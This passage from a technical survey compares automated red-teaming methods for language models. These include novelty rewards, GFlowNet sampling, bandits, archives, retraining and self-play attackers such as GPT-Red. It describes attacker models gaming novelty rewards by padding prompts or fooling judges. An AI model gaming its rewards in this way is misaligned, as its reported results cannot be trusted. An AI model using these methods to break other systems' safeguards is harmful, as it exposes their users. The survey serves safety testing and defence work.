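An attacker can also raise its novelty score without finding anything new. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that every extra term in a reward gives the model something else to exploit. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could increase diversity by adding arbitrary text to its attacks, so they introduced the length penalty. *AutoPI* cites a 2025 paper on RL-Hammer, the prompt-injection attacker mentioned earlier, in which attackers inflated diversity scores by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant openings.

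Neither multiplication nor gating prevents this, because a padded copy of a working attack usually still works. Suppose padding lowers the effective but familiar attack's success score from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises its novelty score from 0.1 to 0.6. The product rises from 0.09 to 0.48, above the 0.36 for the different attack. Beutel and colleagues' length penalty can halve the reward, which would reduce the padded copy's score to 0.24. That is below the different attack's score but still above the 0.09 for the unpadded original.

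*AutoPI* argues that counting techniques is harder to exploit, because changing capital letters or adding an irrelevant opening doesn't change the technique. But labels also have a weakness. In CoFiBreak, an attack can earn credit by adding a neglected tactic to one turn and keeping the tactic that already works in the others. Song and colleagues intended this, because it lets the attacker explore without giving up a success. With the group shares from the earlier example, an attack that uses the common tactic in four turns and the rare one in the fifth earns 0.35, even if the rare tactic contributed nothing, compared with 0.22 for using only the common one.

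Testers can check whether a supposedly new tactic matters by removing it and running the attack again several times. If the success rate stays the same, the tactic probably didn't matter. Testers also have to check the target model's replies, since an attacker that earns a novelty reward for anything the judge accepts may learn many different ways to fool the judge.

### Google's reward for new techniques

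Google also appears to reward its automated attacker for finding new manipulation techniques and not for new wordings. *AutoPI* attributes this to Google's safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but says that Google has not published its list of techniques or any figures for how many the attacker covers. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the company decides that a technique is new, or whether the reward broadens the search.

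Another result that *AutoPI* attributes to Google suggests that finding many techniques isn't enough. An adaptive attacker with 150 attempts per scenario broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to one kind of technique, it broke the same model in 64%. The unrestricted attacker could also use that technique, so it evidently hadn't explored it thoroughly. A novelty reward could make this worse, because the attacker would earn less for continuing to work on a technique it has already found.

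## Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

Novelty rewards change what the attacker is rewarded for, but it still learns to maximize its average reward, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Another approach instead trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to that prompt's reward.

If $R(x)$ is the reward of prompt $x$, which has to be positive, the attacker should satisfy

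$$\pi(x)=\frac{R(x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{x'}R(x')^{1/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ is the *reward temperature*. At $\tau=1$, probabilities are proportional to rewards. Lower temperatures raise the rewards to a higher power, which favors the best attacks more strongly. The table applies the formula to the toy example, with one prompt per family and each prompt's chance of success as its reward.

| Temperature $\tau$ | Power | Family A | Family B | Family C | Success rate |
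|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 52% | 43% | 4% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 59% | 41% | 0.4% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 86% | 14% | almost 0 | 59% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 97% | 3% | almost 0 | 60% |

At $\tau=1$, the attacker's success rate is only seven percentage points lower than if it used A every time, and it still tries B often. At $\tau=0.05$, it uses A almost every time. The variety of attacks therefore depends on the temperature, much as it depends on the weight of a KL penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning.

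High temperatures can instead send most attempts to bad prompts, because a real target has far more of them than good ones. Suppose A and B contain ten prompts each and C contains 1,000. At $\tau=1$, C gets 82% of the attempts because its small rewards add up, and the success rate is 14%, about what it was before training. At $\tau=0.1$, C gets almost no attempts and A gets 86% again.

### Generative flow networks

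A GFlowNet (*generative flow network*) learns to sample prompts in proportion to their reward. The name comes from an analogy with water in branching pipes. The empty prompt is the source, each possible next token is a branch, and each finished prompt is an outlet. The attacker's token probabilities determine how the water divides among the branches, and training adjusts them until the amount of water reaching each outlet equals that prompt's reward.

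Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced the loss that the first red-teaming work with GFlowNets used. For text, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\Big(\log Z+\sum_{t}\log\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log R(x)\Big)^2,$$

where $R(x)$ already includes the effect of the temperature. The *normalizing constant* $Z$ is the total reward of all possible prompts, or all the water that enters the pipes. Nobody can add up that many rewards, so training learns an estimate of $Z$ along with the attacker. The sum is the log probability that the attacker writes $x$, token by token. The last term is the log of the reward. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then $\pi(x)=R(x)/Z$, as intended. Molecules and other objects that a model can build in several different orders need an extra term, but text written from left to right has only one order.

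In the toy example, $Z$ is 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.05, or 1.15. The untrained attacker uses A 5% of the time, so the expression inside the brackets is log(1.15 × 0.05 / 0.60), or −2.3. The value is negative because A is too rare, so training makes it more common. For C, the value is +2.9, so training makes it less common. All three values are zero when the shares are 52%, 43% and 4%.

A wrong estimate of $Z$ adds the same error to every prompt's value. If the estimate were 0.115, even the ideal attacker would have a value of −2.3 for each prompt, and training would push up the probability of every prompt in the batch. These pushes cancel when averaged over many fresh prompts, but in a small batch they favor whichever prompts were sampled. This is one source of GFlowNets' known instability.

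The loss depends only on a prompt's reward and the attacker's current probability of writing that prompt, so the prompts can come from any source. The attacker can therefore keep learning from a successful prompt it found thousands of updates ago, whereas methods such as GRPO work best with prompts the current attacker has just written.

### Zero and binary rewards

A reward of zero makes the loss infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Implementations therefore replace zeros with a small positive number, whose size affects how often the trained attacker fails. Suppose the reward is a pass-or-fail score multiplied by the untrained attacker's probability of writing the prompt. Each prompt either always works or always fails, and 0.1% of the untrained attacker's attempts work. If failures score 0.001 instead of zero, their total reward is about the same as that of the successes,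 so an attacker that samples exactly in proportion to reward still fails about half the time. If failures score 0.00001, it fails about 1% of the time. But a very small score also produces very large losses on failed prompts, which can outweigh the rest of the training signal.

With a binary reward, every success scores 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so no temperature can make the reward favor one success over another. In the example, the ideal attacker is nearly the same as the filtered model described earlier, which is the untrained attacker with its unsuccessful attacks removed. This preserves variety among the successful attacks, but the reward does not push the attacker toward severe failures of the target model over mild ones.

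Failures also all receive the same reward. When a batch contains only failures, this loss pushes the attacker back toward its starting point without indicating which failures came closest to succeeding. A graded reward avoids both problems but makes the attacker depend on the judge's ranking.

### Training in two stages

In their 2024 work, Lee and colleagues multiplied a score for toxicity by a score for naturalness:

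$$R(x)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log s(x,y)\big]\Big)\cdot\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x).$$

Here $s(x,y)$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that reply $y$ is toxic, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that the attacker would have written prompt $x$ before this training. They set $\tau$ to 0.1 and averaged over five replies to each prompt.

Because the formula averages logarithms, it heavily penalizes attacks that work only some of the time. Suppose successful replies score 0.99 and failed ones 0.01, and prompts from family A succeed 60% of the time while those from family B succeed 50% of the time. The toxicity part of the formula then makes a prompt from A 99 times as likely as one from B. If the formula averaged the scores first and then took the tenth power, the prompt from A would be only about six times as likely.

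The naturalness part favors short prompts, since each extra token lowers the prompt's probability. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts with nearly perfect toxicity scores. The shortest has a log probability of −26, and the other two have −83 and −88. An ideal attacker would write the shortest more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others.

Lee and colleagues found it difficult to balance the two parts. When they varied $\tau$ from 0.01 to 1, the attacker lost much of either its variety or its success. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small model with safety training, the GFlowNet attacker succeeded only 12% of the time.

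They therefore added a second stage. During GFlowNet training, they saved every prompt with a toxicity score above 0.7 and a log probability above −100. They then went back to the starting attacker and trained it to imitate the saved prompts, weighting each equally. This raised the success rate against Gemma from 12% to 85%. For another target, Llama-2-7b-chat, the second stage took two hours, compared with 42 for the first.

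Because the weights are equal, the final attacker no longer samples in proportion to the reward. It imitates a filtered collection, which is close to what a binary reward would produce, and the GFlowNet contributes the search that filled the collection. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, that search saved 9,021 prompts, and the retrained attacker succeeded 63% of the time. A curiosity-driven attacker found no prompts good enough to save. This is evidence that the GFlowNet searched better, but not that proportional sampling was the reason, because the GFlowNet attacker also learned from stored prompts.

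The saved prompts are also useful for testing other models. Lee and colleagues rescored them on a new target and repeated only the second stage, which worked much better than using the old attacker unchanged.

Proportional sampling doesn't protect against a bad judge. When Lee and colleagues used an older hate-speech classifier, the attacker learned prompts that Llama 2 plainly refused, yet the classifier scored the paper's examples between 0.72 and 0.96. Their reinforcement-learning attackers had the same problem.

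In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) applied the two-stage method to newer models, with Qwen3-1.7B as the attacker and Gemma 3 4B as the target. An attacker trained only to imitate example attacks succeeded 8% of the time, and one that also went through both further stages succeeded 79% of the time. The average similarity between attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54, so the higher success rate didn't reduce variety. The paper gives no result for the GFlowNet stage alone, so it is unclear whether these newer models also needed the second stage.

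### Comparing attacks in pairs

Stable-GFlowNet, which Kwon and colleagues released in 2026, removes the need to estimate $Z$. Its loss compares two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1,x_2)=\left[\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2.$$

If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often. The normalizing constant $Z$ is the same for both prompts, so it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities.

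Let $f(x)=\log\pi(x)-\log R(x)$, the log error of the attacker's probability apart from the unknown constant. The loss is then $(f(x_1)-f(x_2))^2$. If the attacker writes the two prompts independently, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_1)^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[f(x_1)]\,\mathbb{E}[f(x_2)]+\mathbb{E}[f(x_2)^2]=2\big(\mathbb{E}[f^2]-\mathbb{E}[f]^2\big)=2\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

The variance is zero only if $f$ has the same value $c$ for every prompt the attacker can write. In that case $\pi(x)=e^cR(x)$, and because probabilities add up to 1, $e^c=1/Z$. The ideal attacker is therefore the same as with trajectory balance.

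For the untrained attacker in the toy example, $f$ is −2.5 for A, −1.2 for B and +2.8 for C, and the average loss is 6.0. At the ideal shares, $f$ is −0.14 for all three and the loss is zero.

However, a low loss doesn't guarantee variety. Ignoring C, suppose the attacker uses A 99.9% of the time and B 0.1%. The average loss is only 0.09, because B rarely appears in a pair. Stored prompts can help by bringing rarely used attacks back into the comparison. Kwon and colleagues take a third of each batch from a store of earlier high-scoring prompts, which they keep varied by excluding close matches.

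They also filter out two kinds of unreliable reward. The first is random variation, since the same attack can get different scores on different attempts. Training skips any pair whose log rewards differ by less than a threshold. They set the threshold to 0.5, which excludes pairs whose rewards are within a factor of about 1.65, so training would never compare A directly with B. The balance between A and B would depend on comparing each with C. Kwon and colleagues prove that the ideal attacker stays the same as long as the remaining comparisons connect all the prompts, directly or through other prompts. If low-scoring prompts disappeared from the batches, those connections would be lost, and nothing would control the balance between similarly successful attacks.

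The second filter penalizes gibberish, which classifiers sometimes score too highly. It averages the log probabilities of the seven least likely tokens in a prompt. If the average is too low, the log reward becomes −300, which is practically a reward of zero. Unlike Lee and colleagues' naturalness score, the filter doesn't change the reward of ordinary prompts, so it doesn't favor the shortest ones.

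The table gives results for 1,024 attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaged over three trials. The last column counts clusters of successful attacks with similar embeddings.

| Attacker | Success rate | Unique successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method | 91.7% | 3.0 |
| PPO with a curiosity reward | 36.8% | 4.0 |
| GFlowNet with trajectory balance | 93.8% | 17.7 |
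| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33.0 |
| Jailbreak-R1, not retrained for this target | 7.4% | 75.3 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134.0 |

Stable-GFlowNet found more than seven times as many unique attacks as the ordinary GFlowNet, at about the same success rate. But the description of the ordinary GFlowNet doesn't mention Lee and colleagues' second stage, so the advantage over their full method may be smaller.

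Safety training gives further evidence that Stable-GFlowNet's attacks were broader. After training on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, the target still failed on 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's, whereas after training on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, it failed on only 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's. But the 134 clusters may represent far fewer tactics, since all six examples that Kwon and colleagues print for their method ask for a slogan, a name or a title.

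Much of the improvement came from the gibberish filter. The attacker found 14 unique attacks with trajectory balance and a naturalness score like Lee and colleagues'. Replacing that score with the filter raised the count to 67. The pairwise loss then raised it to 108, and skipping similar rewards raised it to 121.

The pairwise form doesn't seem to matter. Kwon and colleagues also tried penalizing the distance between each prompt's $f$ and the batch average, and found 106 unique attacks. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) had already described this way of avoiding a learned $Z$. Within a batch, the average squared difference over all pairs is twice the average squared distance from the mean, so the two losses differ only by a constant factor. Yet the success rate was 82.9% with pairs and 91.4% with the batch average. A gap that large between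 equivalent losses probably reflects chance or a difference in the size of the updates. It also makes the smaller gain from skipping similar rewards, from 108 to 121, hard to interpret.

### The same optimum as reinforcement learning

For text, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty or an entropy bonus has the same aim as matching a distribution, although research on GFlowNets often treats maximizing a reward and matching a distribution as incompatible. As shown earlier, the best attacker under a KL penalty produces each text $x$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Bartoldson and colleagues use this expression as the GFlowNet's reward, so both methods have the same optimum.

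The equivalence also works in the other direction. *SkillFlow* (2026) proves that an attacker that samples in proportion to $R(x)^{1/\tau}$ is the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\log R(x)]+\tau H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the attacker's entropy. Proportional sampling is therefore the optimum of reinforcement learning with a logarithmic reward and an entropy bonus.

Some of the confusion comes from other uses of GFlowNets, in which a model can build the same object in several ways. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) points out that GFlowNets and entropy-regularized reinforcement learning generally give different results in that case. Ordinary entropy-regularized reinforcement learning favors objects that the model can build in more ways. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) describes how extra rewards at each step restore the equivalence, though left-to-right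 text doesn't need them.

On fresh prompts, Kwon and colleagues' loss makes a prompt more likely if $\log R(x)-\log\pi(x)$ is above average. This is a standard reinforcement-learning update for a logarithmic reward with an entropy bonus, and it subtracts an average much as GRPO does.

In practice, sampling in proportion to the reward differs from adding an entropy bonus to the ordinary reward partly because it works on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each attack family has one prompt, the attacker starts with no preference among them, and testers want it to use A 1.2 times as often as B. Sampling in proportion to the reward gives this ratio and uses A 12 times as often as C. An entropy bonus with the ordinary reward needs a weight of about 0.55 to give the same ratio, and it then uses A only 2.7 times as often as C. The attacker's overall success rate is 53% with the first method and 47% with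 the second. A logarithmic reward can therefore keep similarly successful attacks in balance while still discouraging those that rarely work. But it also treats the gap between scores of 0.001 and 0.01 as equal to the gap between 0.1 and 1, so small errors in the judge's lowest scores matter much more.

The method also differs in using stored prompts, which lets many machines search at once. Bartoldson and colleagues had several copies of the attacker write prompts to a shared store while another machine trained on them. With GPT-2 as both attacker and target, this cut training from 11.9 hours on one processor to 1.7 hours on four. The success rate fell slightly, from 96.6% to 94.5%, but the average distance between attacks fell more sharply, from 0.65 to 0.42, and using 64 processors raised it only to 0.49. With newer Llama models, training fell from 37.4 hours on one processor to 5.7 hours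 on eight, and the distance rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the GFlowNet loss. Lee and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attackers maximized the toxicity score instead of its logarithm, so their optimum differed from the GFlowNet's. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same logarithmic reward, preference for randomness and stored prompts.

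Sinha and colleagues show that GRPO can also be used to aim for proportional sampling. They divide each reward by the share of the group that produced the same outcome. For the untrained toy attacker, the adjusted rewards are 12 for A, 3.3 for B and 0.06 for C, so training shifts attempts toward A and B. At shares of 52%, 43% and 4%, all three adjusted rewards are 1.15, so no family has an advantage.

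In the grid test described earlier, where GRPO settled mostly on one of the four equally rewarding regions, this method found all four. FlowRL, which borrows from GFlowNets, did no better than GRPO, so a method built on the idea of proportional sampling can still collapse. Sinha and colleagues did not test their correction on red-teaming, where it would need a rule for which attacks count as the same outcome. If it treated every differently worded prompt as a separate outcome, each prompt in a group of 16 would have a share of 1/16. Dividing by that share would make every reward 16 times as large, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the change.

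## Dividing a query budget between exploring and exploiting

The reward determines which attacks a search ranks highest, but a tester also has to decide how to use a limited number of queries. *Exploitation* means repeating or refining attacks that have already worked, and *exploration* means trying attacks whose success rate is still uncertain.

Suppose a tester can send 1,000 queries to the target in the toy example. Using them all on family A yields 600 successes on average, all of one kind. Dividing them evenly among the families yields about 383 successes of three kinds.

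### How the aim changes the split

If the tester needs to find only one failure, the split hardly matters here. Finding it takes 1.7 queries on average with A and 2.6 with an even mix.

Finding the worst failure is harder, because the most harmful replies may come from a family that rarely works. If they come from C, a tester who follows success rates will probably give up on C too early. The tester needs a separate score for severity and has to keep trying families with low success rates long enough to see how harmful their successes are.

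To estimate a failure rate, the tester first has to decide how common each family is among the prompts of interest. If the shares match the untrained attacker's, the true rate is 14.5%. The estimate is most precise when each family gets queries in proportion to its share times the standard deviation of its results, which puts 64% of the queries on C, 27% on B and 9% on A. A search that favored A would give an estimate closer to 60%.

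Finding every kind of failure takes fewer queries than the even split uses. With 59 queries on C, the tester has a 95% chance of at least one success, and B and A need only five and four queries for the same chance. The other 932 queries could go to A, for a total of about 567 successes. But this assumes the tester already knows the families and their success rates. A family that works once in 2,000 attempts would need about 6,000 queries for a 95% chance of one success.

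### Bandits and the upper-confidence rule

Without that knowledge, the tester has to learn the success rates while spending the budget. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each option is an *arm*. A common strategy is the upper-confidence rule, which picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}},$$

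where $\hat\mu_i$ is the success rate of arm $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the tester has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of attempts. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and $c$ sets its size. The table shows an invented state after 100 attempts, with $c=\sqrt2$.

| Family | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
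| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The rule picks B next. Although A has worked more often, the tester knows less about B, and B could still turn out to be better. Over 1,000 attempts, the rule would allocate roughly 725 to A, 245 to B and 30 to C, for about 559 successes. There would still be about a one in five chance that every attempt on C failed.

Researchers usually judge a bandit by its *regret*, the expected number of successes it loses by not always using the best arm:

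$$\text{Regret}(T)=T\mu^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_t\right].$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the best arm's success rate, and $X_t$ is 1 if attempt $t$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Over 1,000 queries, the even split has a regret of 217 and the upper-confidence rule about 41. Using only A has a regret of zero, so the search that minimizes regret never tries B or C. Spending 59 queries on C would probably reveal a weakness there, but it would add 32 to the regret. Regret is therefore the wrong standard for a tester who wants coverage, unless the reward changes too. If only the first success in each family counts, using only A earns 1 and succeeding in all three families earns 3.

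### Choosing among ten attack styles

In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas and colleagues trained ten attackers, each for one style, such as role play or slang. A bandit then chose which attacker to use against a given target. The reward was a safety classifier's yes-or-no verdict on the target's reply. They compared the upper-confidence rule with a simpler one, *ε-greedy*, which uses the most successful style so far 90% of the time and a random style otherwise.

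Choosing styles with the ε-greedy bandit instead of at random raised first-attempt success against Llama 3.1 8B from 55.8% to 58.7%, or about three more of the 104 test requests. The bandit also chose styles much less evenly, with normalized entropy falling from 0.98 to 0.67. For attackers trained without reinforcement learning, success rose more, from 38.5% to 50.9%. These tests used the weak standard mentioned earlier, which counts any response without refusal phrases as a success.

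The best rule depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4o, ε-greedy succeeded more often on the first attempt (36.6% versus 29.8%), while the upper-confidence rule succeeded more often within ten attempts (93.3% versus 85.6%). Concentrating on one style helps when there is only one attempt, but over ten attempts a second style can succeed where the first fails.

Ziakas and colleagues also propose using the bandit's choices to diagnose each model's weaknesses, but the most-used style differed between the two rules on three of the four targets for which they report shares. For GPT-3.5-turbo, ε-greedy spent 71% of its attempts on uncommon dialects, whereas the upper-confidence rule spent 10% on them and 35% on historical scenarios. Early luck can determine which style a greedy rule settles on. With a small budget, the upper-confidence rule can keep choosing weaker styles, because a style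 tried 100 times in 1,000 attempts still has a bonus of 0.37, enough to outweigh a large difference in success rates. A tester who wants a diagnosis should report each style's success rate and number of attempts.

### Choosing among millions of combinations

A bandit can also handle more options than anyone could try. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) combines about 50,500 harmful requests with 13,300 tactics collected from the internet, which gives more than 670 million pairs. The main tests allowed 10,000 attempts.

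Their bandit generalizes from similar pairs. At each attempt, a small neural network estimates the success rate of each of 500 random pairs from their embeddings. The bandit then draws a random score around each estimate, with a wider spread for unfamiliar pairs, and uses the pair with the highest score. This method is called *Thompson sampling*, and the width of the spread controls how much the bandit explores. The reward is a safety classifier's assessment of the reply. Once a pair has succeeded, the bandit can't choose it again.

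The table gives results against Llama-3-70B.

| How the pairs were chosen | Successes | Distinct requests | Distinct tactics | Similarity between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
| Bandit with more exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
| Bandit with more exploitation | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

Both bandits found more distinct requests and tactics than random choice because they wasted fewer attempts on hopeless pairs of request and tactic, so adaptive choice doesn't have to reduce variety. But there was a trade-off between the two bandits, as the one that exploited more had almost three times as many successes but covered fewer requests, using each successful request about four times. It could reuse requests because the rule against repetition blocks only the exact pair, so a request that works with one tactic can succeed again with another.

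The exploiting bandit's larger number of tactics is harder to interpret because people online often describe the same trick in different words. When Zymet and colleagues grouped the successful tactics by meaning, they found only nine families.

The exploiting bandit also learned a policy more specific to its target. When trained on Mistral-7B and then used on Llama-3-70B, it succeeded 25.4% of the time, compared with 45.0% for one trained on Llama itself. The exploring bandit lost nothing in the same transfer, succeeding 18.4% of the time compared with 15.5% when trained on Llama. Both transferred bandits did better than random choice, which succeeded 8.8% of the time. All three targets in the study are older open-weight models, and the same classifier supplied the reward and scored these results.

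### The same budget spent two ways

*AutoPI* measures the trade-off most clearly. It compares two searches against Qwen3.6-35B, each with up to 529 attempts per scenario. One starts from a benchmark's standard prompt injection and keeps reworking it. The other, the coverage setting from the earlier comparison, tries every sub-technique on its list and then reworks the failures.

The exploiting search broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques, and the exploring search broke 42.9% using 31. The exploiting search had found all 20 of its techniques by attempt 100, so its last 400 attempts added nothing for a tester who wants to know which techniques still work. In 99% of its successes, it kept a technique from the original injection. The exploring search had found 24 techniques by attempt 100 and continued to find more.

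Exploitation also needs a good starting point. On a second benchmark, the same standard injection failed in all 41 scenarios when used unchanged. Reworking it succeeded in 12 of them, while the exploring search succeeded in 14. The difference is small, but exploitation no longer had the large advantage it had on the first benchmark.

Exploring instead of exploiting may lower the success rate much less than it raises coverage. *AutoPI* cites an experiment from *ASPIRE* in which exploration alone succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81 distinct vulnerabilities, while exploitation alone succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24.

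### Keeping the best attack in each cell

Bandit algorithms are used to choose where to send the next query, while archives are used to choose which earlier results to keep and build on. Rainbow Teaming, the grid-based method from 2024 described earlier, adapted the MAP-Elites algorithm. Its grid gives the search a starting point in every cell where it has found an attack, including cells where success is rare.

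In the toy example, if the archive has one cell for each family, the best attack from C keeps its place even if it rarely works, because attacks from A can't replace it. If the cells instead represent two harmful topics, such as fraud and harassment, attacks from A could fill both, and the archive would look complete with only one family in it. The reward is the same in both cases, so the definition of the cells determines which differences the search preserves, and it partly replaces a novelty reward.

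A grid with more cells preserves finer differences between attacks but leaves fewer queries for each cell. Ten harm categories and ten attack styles make 100 cells, so 1,000 queries spread evenly allow ten per cell. An empty cell might mean that the target is safe there, or that ten attempts were too few.

EvoFlint has cells for six categories of harm but none for attack styles, because Qiao and colleagues argue that conversational attacks don't fit neatly into a list of styles. Each cell holds up to 15 plans, and the search keeps them different from one another by comparing embeddings of their descriptions. The search scores a new plan on its average distance from its nearest neighbors in the cell and on how well its fitness compares with theirs. The plan enters if no existing plan ranks above it on these two scores, by the same rule that EvoFlint uses for its two-part fitness, described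 in an earlier section.

This rule keeps novelty out of the fitness score, but it can still admit useless plans. As described, it admits the most isolated plan however badly that plan performs, because no other plan beats it on distance. The plan is removed only when the cell overflows and the plan has the worst combined rank. Against GPT-4o, the cells ended with four to ten plans each, so they apparently never filled up.

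The archive's main benefit is a separate result for each category. EvoFlint succeeded on 35.8% of the test behaviors against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the rate was 91% for cybercrime, 9% for other illegal activity and 0% for chemical and biological harm. A safety team could learn very little from the average about where to work next. Against GPT-5.4, the rate was 88% for cybercrime and 47% for chemical and biological harm.

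Qiao and colleagues attribute Claude's zero result to safeguards specific to that category, though they note that a longer search might have found something. With 15 candidates per category in each of five generations, the search tried about 75 new plans in that category. Qiao and colleagues don't report how varied the plans were or include a run without the archive, so the experiment doesn't show whether the archive improved the search.

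### Dropping strategies early

A search can also save queries by giving up on an attack before the test is over. EvoFlint ends a conversation after three refusals in a row. A similar rule for whole families would be risky. A tester who abandons a family after ten straight failures would almost never abandon family B by mistake, but would abandon family C 60% of the time.

*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) drops redundant strategies. Its attacker writes a general strategy, and a second model applies it to a harmful request. The January 2025 version of the paper describes two checks that come before the safety evaluation. The first tests whether the strategy is too similar to earlier ones, and the second tests whether the rewritten prompt still asks for the original harm. If either check fails, the attempt ends with a penalty. The attacker can earn a reward for success only if it passes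 both, so it can't make up for repetition with a high success score.

The 2025 version tests this idea separately on ten targets, measuring the average success rate of each attacker's 100 best strategies. Early stopping raised the average across targets only slightly, from 18.1% to 20.7%. When the attacker also earned reward for succeeding against a weakened copy of the target, early stopping raised the average more, from 26.0% to 36.0%. This makes sense if both methods address the same shortage of useful feedback, the weakened copy by making successes more common and early stopping by removing repeated attempts.

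A second test is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues defended each target against the strategies from the first search, then searched again. With early stopping alone, the average success rate rose from 20.7% before the defense to 35.9% after it. A defense should not make a target easier to attack, so something else probably changed between the two searches.

### Removing the reward for known attacks

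In all of these methods, a successful attack keeps working, so a search guided by success may keep returning to it. One remedy is to withhold the reward for attacks already found, as Zymet and colleagues do for exact pairs. Novelty rewards are a more gradual version. Both need a rule for deciding which attacks are the same, and the search can exploit a rule that is too narrow.

Retraining the target avoids the need for such a rule. If the target learns to resist one attack, other attacks that depend on the same weakness should stop working too, however different they look. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained the target to refuse the successful prompts found so far. After each round, they restored the attacker to its original state and emptied its store of past attacks.

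The toy example shows why the reset matters. Suppose the attacker has learned to use A 99.9% of the time, and safety training then makes A useless. The attacker now fails almost every time and rarely tries anything else, so it has little to learn from. An attacker that starts again from its original habits tries B 15% of the time and will soon find that B works. Another round of safety training then makes B useless too, leaving only C.

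Yun and colleagues applied Active Attacks to a GFlowNet attacker and compared it with an ordinary GFlowNet attacker that had the same number of queries. They trained one copy of the target on each attacker's prompts, then tested each copy against the other attacker. The ordinary attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained with Active Attacks, while the Active Attacks attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against the other copy. The paper describes this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but the ratio is large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero. The more useful result is that safety training on the ordinary attacker's prompts left the target vulnerable to nearly a third of the Active Attacks attacker's prompts.

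The extra safety training added only 6% to the training time. Attacks stopped becoming more varied after about five rounds. Yun and colleagues measured variety partly by category of harm because they had found that attacks could look diverse by embedding distance even when nearly all of them belonged to a few categories.

A retrained target may also resist attacks only because it refuses too many requests. The retrained model performed about as well as the original on six general benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics and common sense. None measures whether a model refuses harmless questions.

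### Training attacker and defender together

In *self-play*, the attacker and the target learn at the same time. OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way against a variety of defender models. GPT-Red earned reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earned reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so refusing to do anything would not earn them the reward. The environments specified what the attacker controlled, such as part of a file or the body of an email.

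OpenAI says that stronger defenders force GPT-Red to find stronger and more diverse attacks. There is good evidence that GPT-Red became a strong attacker. On an internal copy of a public prompt-injection contest, it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. These scenarios differed from the ones it trained on. An early version also discovered a new class of direct prompt injections that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1.

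The evidence for diversity is weaker. The paper on GPT-Red reports OpenAI's observation that some training methods made attackers more likely to settle on a narrow class of strategies. *AutoPI* reports that this happened when the attacker trained against a single defender.

Several defenders can give an attacker a reason to learn more than one strategy, but only if it adapts to each defender. Suppose there are three copies of the toy target, each completely resistant to a different family. An attacker that can't tell them apart does best by always using A, which succeeds 40% of the time on average. If it can tell from the replies which copy resists A, it can use B on that copy and raise its average success rate to 57%. GPT-Red can observe replies and revise its attacks, so it has this incentive. But even the adaptive attacker in the example never has a reason to use C.

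In Tava's experiments, retraining the target delayed the narrowing of attacks but did not prevent it. Active Attacks may have done better because it reset the attacker each time, whereas Tava's attacker kept its learned behavior. The two studies also used different training methods and measures of variety, so comparing them doesn't show how much the reset contributed.

If the attacks narrow, the defender trains on a narrower range of them. *AutoPI* cites a study in which researchers expanded a model's safety training with attacks that clustered on two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Training can also become unstable when the attacker and defender both change. Bullwinkel and colleagues developed their version of GRPO partly because earlier researchers had reported this instability.

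### Comparing results when the target changes

Self-play and repeated retraining suit a developer who can change the target and wants to find and fix many weaknesses. They are less suited to an outside evaluator, who usually can't retrain the model and needs to describe the version that people will use. With a fixed target, a bandit works well for finding many failures quickly, and an archive is better for learning which kinds occur.

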